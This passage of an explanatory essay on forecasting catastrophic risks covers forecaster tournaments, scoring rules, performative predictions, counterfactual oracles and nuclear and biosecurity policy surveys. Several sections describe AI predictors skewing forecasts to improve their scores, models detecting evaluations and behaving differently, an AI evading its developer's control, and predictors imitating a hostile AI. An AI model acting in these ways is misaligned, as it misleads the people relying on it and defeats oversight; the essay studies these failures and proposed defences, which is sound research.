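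Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, it reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were also too low, because the experts may simply have expected faster progress everywhere, which turned out to be right for AI. Both groups expected too much of green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

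The AI surprises also probably shared a cause, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated mistakes would be. Some experts consulted by Astral Codex Ten thought one large, correlated error could explain the whole pattern, while others suspected that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly works badly for AI. Forecasters have kept underestimating AI. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year.

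The forecasters' risk estimates rose when they assumed faster AI progress. Hadshar reports that, after the tournament, superforecasters who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% raised it to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Experts raised their estimate from 2% to 6% on the same assumption, so the gap between the groups narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold.

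The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views deserved more trust, but the correlations between short-range accuracy and long-range views were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This lends some support to the complaint in a forum post, *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, that the tournament's long-range numbers are more like opinion polls than forecasts. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

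### Forecasts over decades

Most old long-range forecasts are little help in judging whether people can predict events decades ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many are too vague to score, or depend on information that is no longer available.

A rare exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts that specialists and other educated people made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Some forecasts were about which countries would openly become nuclear powers. Others, made only in 1997, were about where borders would change or regions would break away. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance.

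Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the others were wrong 45% of the time. On border changes, specialists did no better than anyone else, and accuracy declined with longer forecasts two and a half times as fast as it did on proliferation.

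The result on proliferation is encouraging, but it rests on fifteen specialists and only three countries that became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The events being forecast were also much more common than existential catastrophes. About 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change within 25 years.

The same study shows how a period without a catastrophe can make low estimates look better than they are. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 against 0.73 for the others, where higher is worse. They recommended logarithmic scoring for catastrophes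 because it penalises forecasters more heavily for giving a very low probability to something that then happens. That would give forecasters a better incentive, but 25 years without a catastrophe would still be weak evidence about the size of the risk. Such a period is only 1.25 times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1%.

### Breaking the risk into steps

A forecaster can also split a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, to try to avoid judging a tiny probability directly. Hadshar cites an estimate by philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Carlsmith gave 65% to such systems being feasible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to make than attractive but dangerous ones, and 65% to some of the dangerous ones causing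 damage on that scale. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the product of the four figures is about 14%.

People can argue about each step more easily than about the total, but small disagreements multiply. Someone who lowered each of Carlsmith's numbers by a third would get less than 3%. Using more steps can also lower the total, because a forecaster who never goes above 90% will give ten almost certain steps a combined probability of only 35%. If the steps describe just one route to disaster, the result leaves out all the others.

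Splitting a risk into steps is more useful for locating a disagreement. The tournament's experts gave twice the superforecasters' probability of a nuclear catastrophe but more than seven times their probability of nuclear extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction, 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. The Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of war. Better climate models could narrow that gap, but more argument about the chance of war probably wouldn't.

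Even estimates of the chance of war depend on which past events forecasters count. Most teams put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, of which there had been one or two in 77 years. One team wrote that this choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Some forecasters applied the rule of three, which says that if something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, its probability is probably below 3/*n*. For 77 years, this gives an upper limit of about 4% a year, which is consistent with almost any estimate in the tournament.

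The two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory escapes and the use of bioweapons, but their estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens differed by a factor of a hundred. Williams suggested that participants may not have connected their estimates of the steps with their estimate of the overall risk, or that the experts may have had in mind a route they weren't asked about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

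### Near-term events that would change the estimate

Forecasters can also look for events in the next few years that should change a long-range estimate. To build a conditional tree, they start from the distant outcome and work back to earlier events, estimating how likely the outcome would be with and without each one. The Forecasting Research Institute published a case study applying this method to AI risk in August 2024.

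Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will evade its developer's control for a month before 2030. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 15%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 2.5%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. The question is worth asking because either answer would change her estimate considerably. If she gave the event only a 1% chance and it didn't happen, her estimate would fall only to 4.9%.

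A forecaster might put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and draw a conditional tree showing that she would raise it to 15% if an AI system escaped by 2030. The tree makes her reasoning explicit and commits her to revising her estimate. By 2030 it will be clear whether a system escaped, but not whether 15% was the right response, because the link between an escape and the catastrophe is as hard to test as the original 5%.

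Forecasters must also disagree about early events for the outcomes to show whose view of the world is better. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Conditional trees may help find better indicators, and AI forecasters could screen thousands of candidates with little effort, although conditional questions are still one of their weaker areas.

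### Rewarding people for predicting each other

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster gives a personal estimate and also predicts what other skilled forecasters will say. Researchers can check the second prediction immediately. For example, a participant who predicts that the median superforecaster will say 0.4% scores well if the median is 0.38%. The hope is that people who understand others' reasoning well enough to predict their answers are also better at predicting events. There is some evidence of this for short-range questions, but little for long-range ones.

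The tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030, and the highest scorers gave lower estimates of AI extinction risk. Hadshar reports that the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the risk by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall.

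These results are weak grounds for lowering the estimates. Superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts, and they belong to a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other. The method measures how well people predict others' opinions, so if everyone shares a mistake, the top score goes to whoever predicts that mistake most accurately. A language model given enough superforecasters' explanations might score extremely well without being any better at estimating the risk.

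### Asking for very small probabilities

People also find it hard to express a very low probability. In the 1988 and 1997 studies, forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. A forecaster who thought a country had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons therefore gave the same answer as one who thought it impossible.

Finer scales create other problems. When the institute surveyed the public alongside the tournament, people gave far lower estimates of extinction risk in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. A commenter on the institute's announcement put the difference at about a millionfold. An institute staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised them, but that they expected it to be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. Another reader pointed out that even a much smaller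 effect could change the experts' estimates drastically.

The staff member said that researchers had hardly studied low-probability forecasting, and the institute made better methods a priority in its plans for later tournaments. In *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a reader of those plans suggested asking for answers as "1 in *x*" or asking people to compare one risk with another. A forecaster might find it easier to say whether extinction this decade is more or less likely than some event whose frequency is known. Researchers could also give more weight to people who handle small probabilities well in other tests. These methods could help people report their beliefs consistently, but the beliefs might still be wrong.

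People also make errors when they extend a short-term risk to a longer period, which simple arithmetic would prevent. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is a constant 1%, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, people who gave at least a 10% chance for the first five years usually raised their estimates too little for longer periods. Software can do this calculation perfectly, but it still needs a yearly figure and an assumption about how the risk will change.

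Recent tests of small probabilities in language models have mostly concerned the models' own behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely different prompts are to produce an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the most extreme results. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers outputs whose probabilities may range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. It splits the rare output into a series of less rare stages, multiplies their conditional probabilities, and introduces proper scoring rules for judging such small numbers. With enough computing, researchers can in principle check these estimates by running the model again. They can't repeat real-world events this way, which is one reason some of them test forecasters in simulated worlds. Success at predicting a model's rare outputs is therefore little evidence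 of skill at predicting rare wars or pandemics.

### Testing AI on history it hasn't seen

If a model had no knowledge of the past few decades, researchers could ask it to forecast them and check its answers immediately. Astral Codex Ten describes this as the dream experiment for long-range AI forecasting. Researchers might, for instance, train a model only on text written before 1930, then ask it about the next fifty years. They could repeat this from other starting dates and measure how quickly accuracy falls as the forecasts look further ahead.

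Such a model would have much less text to learn from than modern systems, so a poor result might be weak evidence about them. Whoever wrote the questions would also know what had happened. Few people in 1930 would have thought to ask about nuclear weapons, so a question about them would be a hint. The answers would also not be independent, because a single world war would determine the answers to hundreds of questions.

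Leaks of later information would be especially damaging in a test of rare events. Among 1,000 questions about events with a 1% chance, about ten of the events would happen. At the 1.5% rate that an audit found in Murphy's tests, leaks would affect about fifteen questions. Later text is also more likely to mention a disaster that happened than one that didn't, so a few misdated documents could produce most of the apparent skill.

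A careful version of this test could still show whether AI forecasters can predict famines, revolutions and wars decades ahead, which would be much better evidence than anything available now. But it couldn't check forecasts of human extinction, whatever starting date it used, because humans have never gone extinct.

### Setting priorities with unreliable numbers

Some decisions don't depend on which estimate is right. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the chance that it causes extinction differed eightfold. They disagreed on how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on prevention, with superforecasters giving slightly more weight to nuclear weapons.

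Other priorities do depend on whose forecasts one believes. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction by 2100. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over roughly the next century at 3.3% for engineered pathogens and 0.1% for nuclear war. Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. A foundation choosing between pandemic defence and nuclear arms control would reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimates it used, and there is no existing track record it could use to choose between them.

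## Can a prediction change the outcome or mislead the person who asked?

An accurate predictor can still do harm. People may react to its forecast in a way that changes the outcome. The forecast may also describe what an instrument will show after someone has tampered with it, or reproduce what a hostile AI would write. Published forecasts already change events, and people already falsify measurements. The worst versions of these problems can occur only with a pure predictor, which doesn't exist yet, so the evidence about them comes from mathematics, small simulations and argument.

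### Forecasts that change what they predict

A performative prediction changes the chance of the thing it predicts because people react to it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the examples of inflation forecasts, which change how consumers behave, and crime forecasts, which change where the police go. A forecast is self-fulfilling when the reaction moves the outcome towards it, as when a warning that a bank may fail causes a run on the bank. It is self-defeating when the reaction moves the outcome away from it, as when a flood warning leads a town to build a wall that keeps the water out.

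A fixed point is a forecast that stays true once announced. If announcing a probability *p* makes the real chance *f*(*p*), then *p* is a fixed point when *f*(*p*) = *p*. Some questions have several fixed points. Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces 40%, a few nervous depositors withdraw their money and the chance is 40%. If it announces 95%, far more depositors withdraw and the chance is 95%. The AI could honestly announce either, but a true forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for 40% and 0.0475 for 95%. Lower scores are better, so a predictor that chose between the two by score would announce 95%, which makes a run more likely.

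The score rewards certainty, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. If announcing 5% made the chance 5%, and announcing 95% made it 95%, the two forecasts would score equally well. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a self-fulfilling forecast (a fixed point) that lies between two others never has the best expected score.

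Hudson connects this to existential risk, writing that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". A predictor with enough influence could improve its score by making the world simpler, and a world without people might be very simple. To do this, it would have to foresee the effects of its answers and choose them for their score. Training on historical data doesn't directly reward such behaviour, because a forecast can't change outcomes that have already happened.

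Hudson lists four ways it might still arise. The model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Competition might favour models whose forecasts happened to be self-fulfilling. A habit learned from historical data might carry over to a setting where the model has influence. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than today's, which gradually adjusts a network to reduce its errors.

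Current AI forecasters have little opportunity to change outcomes or mislead the people who consult them. Developers often tune them on old questions, whose outcomes are already settled, and a contest forecast about a swimming record is unlikely to affect the swimmer. A forecaster that finance ministries consulted every morning would have much more opportunity.

### When a false forecast scores best

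*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. If the forecast does affect the outcome, the best-scoring forecast may not be true.

Suppose 70% is the only fixed point for a bank run, meaning the only forecast that matches the real chance once announced, and each extra 10 percentage points in the forecast raise the real chance by 2 points. Announcing 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.210, where lower is better. Announcing 77% raises the real chance to about 71% and lowers the score to 0.207, because the gain from a more certain outcome outweighs the penalty for exaggerating. If each extra 10 points instead raised the real chance by 5, the best-scoring forecast would be 100%, although the real chance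 would then be 85%.

For the Brier score, the size of the error follows a simple formula as long as the best forecast is not 0 or 100%:

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *s*(*p* − ½),

where *s* is how much the real chance moves for each unit of change in the forecast. The error grows with the predictor's influence and with the forecast's distance from 50%. In the milder example *s* is 0.2, and the formula gives an exaggeration of about five points.

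Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities it produces. They also simulated 948 cases with five possible outcomes each, in which the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. The simulated worlds reacted linearly to forecasts, so we can infer little from that figure about how large the error would be for a real bank.

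A different scoring rule helps only in limited cases. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that make the error arbitrarily small, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But such a rule might have to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and it would still favour one extreme fixed point over the others. For three or more outcomes, they proved that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses a model with audits and identifies a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only for yes-or-no questions and particular kinds of reaction.

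Changing the training may work better. A developer can start with any forecast, work out how likely the outcome would be if that forecast were made, use that probability as the new forecast, and repeat. Each step trains the model to match a probability that is held constant, so the training doesn't reward it for influencing the outcome. If the forecasts converge, they converge to a fixed point, which is a forecast that equals the probability it produces.

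Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. With their formula, any starting forecast below 60% ends at 10%, and any above 60% ends at 90%. The arbitrary first guess therefore determines whether the bank will probably fail, even though the final forecast is honest and nobody has steered it.

### Hiding the forecast, or asking about each response

Another fix is to ask what will happen if nobody reads the prediction. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a system that does this, the counterfactual oracle, in 2017. A random event sometimes hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and only hidden answers are scored, so the oracle can't raise its score by influencing readers.

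The forecast then describes what would happen if nobody read it. A health ministry can use it to learn how bad an outbreak will be if the ministry does nothing, but not what will happen once the forecast is public. The method also requires people to leave some real forecasts unread and wait for the outcome, which would be hard to justify if one of them might contain a warning of a pandemic.

A user can instead ask what will happen under each possible response. Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the care and a 20% chance with it. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast of 90% triggers the care and a forecast of 20% doesn't. A predictor that optimised its score would forecast exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the care, and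 most of these patients would die.

The hospital could ask for the chance of death with the care and without it, then choose the better option. But only the forecast for the chosen option can be tested. If the predictor gives honest forecasts, the hospital provides the care and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely forecasts a chance of death above 90% with the care, the hospital withholds the care and the expected score improves to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

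In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single predictor does best by being honest. One solution is to choose at random some of the time, so that every option might be tested, but then the hospital must sometimes withhold care that it believes would save a life. Another is to reward the predictor for good outcomes, which requires someone to write down what counts as good in every situation.

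Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each by how much more accurate it is than the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a more predictable option, because that improves every predictor's accuracy equally. Lying also worsens a predictor's score. Suppose one predictor says that 95% of patients will die with the care, and the other honestly says 20%. If the hospital goes by the most favourable forecast for each option, it provides the care. The liar's expected Brier score is then 0.72 and the honest predictor's is 0.16, so the honest one wins because lower scores are better. Hudson proved that the decision-maker chooses its preferred option in every equilibrium, and that only this kind of zero-sum competition can guarantee this.

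The main proof assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities. Real models would make mistakes, and two copies of one model would probably make the same ones. The scheme gives only a weak incentive for honest predictions about options that nobody takes. A stricter rule, which picks an option on which the predictors disagree, fixes this in theory, but slight random errors would make the choice random. Models with some aim other than their score could also agree to lie together. In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, competitive training improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned. These results are encouraging, but the setting is very different from a government choosing how to respond to a threat of war.

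### When the measurement is wrong

A predictor trained on measurements predicts what the measurements will show, even when they are false, as in the example of the stolen diamond. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this becomes a serious problem when people use such a model to choose plans. Someone who always picks the plan predicted to show the most happy people on camera may end up with people who only look happy.

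Searching through more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose a government considers 10,000 plans for enforcing a weapons treaty. Ten would stop all cheating, and 20 would leave inspectors so easy to fool that they record no violations. The predictor correctly forecasts zero recorded violations for all 30. If the government picks one of these 30 at random, it has a two-in-three chance of choosing a plan that hides the cheating, even though such plans were only 0.2% of those it considered.

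Adding sensors helps if they are hard to fool all at once. A more complete solution would extract the model's latent knowledge, which is what it has inferred about the world behind the measurements. A predictor might need to represent the thief to forecast the footage correctly, but training on footage doesn't teach it to report the thief. Researchers have no general method for extracting this knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues therefore looked for uses of a predictor that would be safe without such a method, and they did not count direct planning among them.

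Milder forms of the problem are already common. Published figures settle most forecasting questions, so an AI forecaster asked about an epidemic may accurately predict a government's undercount rather than the true number of cases. The measurements used to judge AI systems are also becoming less reliable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A predictor trained on the results of such tests might forecast the next test well but be badly wrong about how the model behaves after release.

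### Asking about a world with a hostile AI in it

Simulation risk arises because a pure predictor outputs whatever text is most likely, regardless of who would write it. If a user asks for a scientific paper from 20 years ahead, its most likely author may be a hostile AI, which the predictor would then imitate. The user could cause this by accident, for example by asking about future great-grandchildren or share prices on the day they retire. The output can be dangerous even if the predictor is not hostile itself and is less capable than the AI it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust even a human doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

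*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, by Lucassen and co-authors, describes a trade-off between timeout risk from other developers, which users face if they ask for too little, and simulation risk, which they face if they ask for too much. The predictor could also cause other harm, for instance because it is secretly a deceptive agent or because the humans it imitates give dangerous advice. Asking directly for a plan that ends the danger from AI would reduce timeout risk, but probably increase simulation risk by more.

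Ambitious questions are riskier because they describe unlikely worlds. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% chance to a hostile AI controlling what the user will see, and that such an AI would always fake whatever the user had asked for. If the user asks for something that has a 20% chance of appearing in a world without the AI, the chance that the AI produced it is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 5%. If the user asks for a breakthrough with a 0.1% chance, the same calculation gives 91%.

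Lucassen and co-authors pessimistically assume that hostile AIs know the question in advance and can always fake the answer. If the AIs succeeded only one time in ten, the 91% would fall to about 50%, which is still far too high to trust the answer.

Asking can still be better than waiting for a good outcome to happen by itself, as long as the predictor puts the chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists well below 50%. One advantage is that the imagined people only have to work out what should be done. A user could even ask about a world where a nuclear war has left a few researchers alive and working, since their ideas might be useful in our world even though they came too late in theirs.

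According to the 2023 proposal, acting on a predictor's advice can also make later questions more dangerous. If a government does several odd things, a predictor that learns of them may treat them as evidence that a hostile AI is manipulating events. Suppose each odd action is three times as likely in a world with such an AI. If the predictor's initial estimate that one exists is 1%, one action raises it to about 3%, and five independent ones raise it to 71%. In practice, the true explanation, that people are following a harmless predictor, may still be more likely, and a good predictor would account for it. The proposal nevertheless recommends taking a few reasonable-looking actions with broad effects over many odd ones with narrow effects.

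Simulation risk remains theoretical. Language models repeat falsehoods and imitate the people who wrote their training text, so prediction can reproduce an unreliable source, but imitating a superintelligence would take far more capability. Most uses of AI forecasters are also less exposed to this risk than requests for long plans or persuasive essays, which give a hostile author much more room to manipulate the reader. The probability that a ceasefire will last until March, for example, is a single number about the actual world and can soon be checked.

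### LawZero's case for an honest predictor

LawZero, where Bengio and his colleagues are developing the Scientist AI, argues that training can produce an honest predictor with no goals. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains the idea in plain language, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the mathematics.

The method starts by changing the training data so that the model learns that a particular source claimed "the Earth is flat" on a particular date, rather than learning from the bare sentence. This record is true even though the claim is false. The model must then use all the evidence to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat. A user can therefore ask whether a claim is true, rather than what someone would write about it. This should reduce simulation risk, because the model can treat a hostile AI's text as evidence to explain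 rather than text to imitate. The method offers less protection against tampered instruments, because direct measurements enter the data as facts. LawZero's researchers suggest quality checks to catch suspicious measurements.

The model learns to match the probabilities implied by a fixed prior and a fixed dataset, and nothing in its training rewards it for what happens after it answers. It can still learn to predict the effects of its own forecasts through hypothetical questions such as "what would happen if you answered 40%?", though Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these questions is an open problem. If several forecasts would come true once announced, separate software chooses among them by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. In the bank example, the software would announce 40% rather than 95%. The chosen forecast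 still influences the outcome, but people can inspect and dispute the rule used to choose it.

The safety argument concerns the models that training might produce by mistake. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it, with a filter that withholds answers likely to cause harm, would still raise the chance of some specified disaster above a set limit. The theorem is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

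Predictors with random initial settings can be grouped by approximate training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, training would produce a dangerous predictor at most one time in a million.

LawZero's researchers expect *R* to be tiny because a disaster would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and the predictor wrongly approves every turn. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this number illustrative and say the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors could easily be related, since a model that has learned one false idea about psychology might repeat it with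 every user. The researchers expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

The proof is short once these points are granted, but nobody can directly calculate *C* or *R* in practice. The argument assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the results, and that a perfectly trained predictor with its filter would keep the risk within the limit. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, or interactions between several predictors. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of latent knowledge, because the network might encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

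These assumptions would be hard to meet. The design requires training a new model from scratch on relabelled data, because existing language models learned from text without those labels. LawZero has specified what the relabelling must achieve but has not finished a method for doing it. Once such models exist, researchers could look for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, though the claim could still be false if they found none.

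## Can forecasts show which policies would lower the risk?

A government trying to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic needs to know how likely the disaster is and how much each of its options would lower that probability. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people for such estimates in two large surveys, one on nuclear weapons and one on biology. AI forecasters could provide similar estimates far more cheaply, but both people and AI can easily give the wrong kind of probability.

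### Six policies against nuclear war

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045. They defined a catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. In a follow-up survey, nearly all the same people estimated how much each of six policies would change the risk. They also estimated how likely governments were to adopt each policy, and how likely they would be if a nonprofit had $500 million to spend on getting it adopted.

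The most popular policy was a crisis communications network, a secure link that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk during an emergency, in pairs or together. Failsafe reviews were second. In these, each state would search its own systems for ways that a false alarm, technical fault or human error could lead to a launch. The table shows the median estimates.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption without and with $500 million: experts | Chance of adoption without and with $500 million: superforecasters |
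|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20%, 30% | 9%, 12% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5%, 10% | 5%, 7% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10%, 20% | 4%, 5% |
| Treaty to stop making material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5%, 6.5% | 5%, 9% |
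| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

The groups gave estimates of the risk that differed fivefold, but they ranked the policies in almost the same order. A foundation choosing among these six policies could therefore use the ranking without deciding which group was right about the chance of nuclear war.

If the six policies worked independently, the experts' estimates for each would combine to a cut of about 65%, so their estimate of 50% for the whole package suggests that they expected some overlap. The superforecasters' six estimates combine to only 36%, less than the 42% they gave for the package. They may have thought the policies would reinforce each other, but the difference may also come from multiplying medians.

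Participants who expected a lot from the network often mentioned the Cuban Missile Crisis, when poor communication between leaders could have been disastrous. Sceptics pointed out that some states don't use the hotlines they already have, that a leader could use the network to spread false information, and that it wouldn't address the underlying causes of conflict. Some participants thought failsafe reviews would achieve little because accidents are a small part of the risk. About one in ten thought that ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk, because it would slow decisions in a crisis and weaken deterrence.

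The ranking also depends on which policies the researchers chose. Most of the policies involve restraint, while some experts believe that stronger arsenals would deter war better. Few participants had direct experience in Russia, China or the Koreas, whose governments would affect whether several of the policies succeed. Experts with longer careers expected less from the policies than their younger colleagues did.

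### What $500 million might buy

These estimates can give a rough value for spending $500 million on the crisis network. The expected number of deaths averted is the risk of a catastrophe, times the share of that risk the network would remove, times the increase in the chance of adoption, times the number of deaths in a catastrophe. With the study's minimum of 10 million deaths, the experts' medians give

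0.05 × 0.25 × 0.10 × 10,000,000 = 12,500,

or $40,000 for each death averted. The superforecasters' medians give

0.01 × 0.15 × 0.08 × 10,000,000 = 1,200,

or about $420,000 each. Of the roughly tenfold difference, a factor of 5 comes from the risk itself, 1.7 from the effect of the network and 1.25 from the effect of the money.

Multiplying medians is crude, because the person with the median view of the risk may not hold the median view of the network. The study also reports medians of estimates calculated separately for each person, and these are less favourable. The median reduction in risk from the network is 0.85 percentage points for experts, rather than the 1.25 points in the calculation above, and 0.1 points for superforecasters, rather than 0.15. The median expert also expected the money to multiply the chance of adoption by 1.4, which would raise it from 15% to 21% rather than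 25%. For superforecasters the multiplier was 1.3, which would raise the chance from 10% to 13%. With these figures, the cost of averting one death is about $98,000 by the experts' estimates and $1.7 million by the superforecasters'.

The true cost could be much lower, since a large nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people. It could also be higher, because participants judged each policy's effect as if work on it began immediately but allowed three more years when estimating its chance of adoption, and some of the risk would already have passed by then. Williams and colleagues advised against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because they hadn't asked separately about the least likely and most destructive wars, which probably account for much of the value of prevention.

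Even so, a rough calculation can be enough for some decisions. A government agency willing to spend several million dollars to prevent one death would support the project under any of these figures. A charity that could save a life elsewhere for $5,000 would reject it under all of them, unless it gave much more weight to the largest wars. A funder willing to spend up to $200,000 per death prevented would decide based on whether it trusted the experts or the superforecasters.

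### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) covered a biological danger that was changing much faster. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, who estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 and how various advances in AI would change that chance.

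The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% assuming AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for solutions to problems in laboratory experiments. The median estimate was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI allowed half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. With safeguards in place, the median estimate fell back to 0.4%.

Under the safeguards described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI companies would keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards would lower the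 yearly chance of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points, which would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year.

To estimate how much the safeguards would help in practice, a government also needs to know when AI will reach such capabilities. The participants were badly wrong about this. Most thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

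An overall risk of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% if AI passes the test are consistent only if the chance of passing is at most 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The experts' overall estimate therefore depended on AI being unlikely to pass so soon. A reader could in principle switch to the 1.5% estimate as soon as AI passed, because that estimate didn't depend on how likely passing was.

### A laboratory trial that surprised the experts

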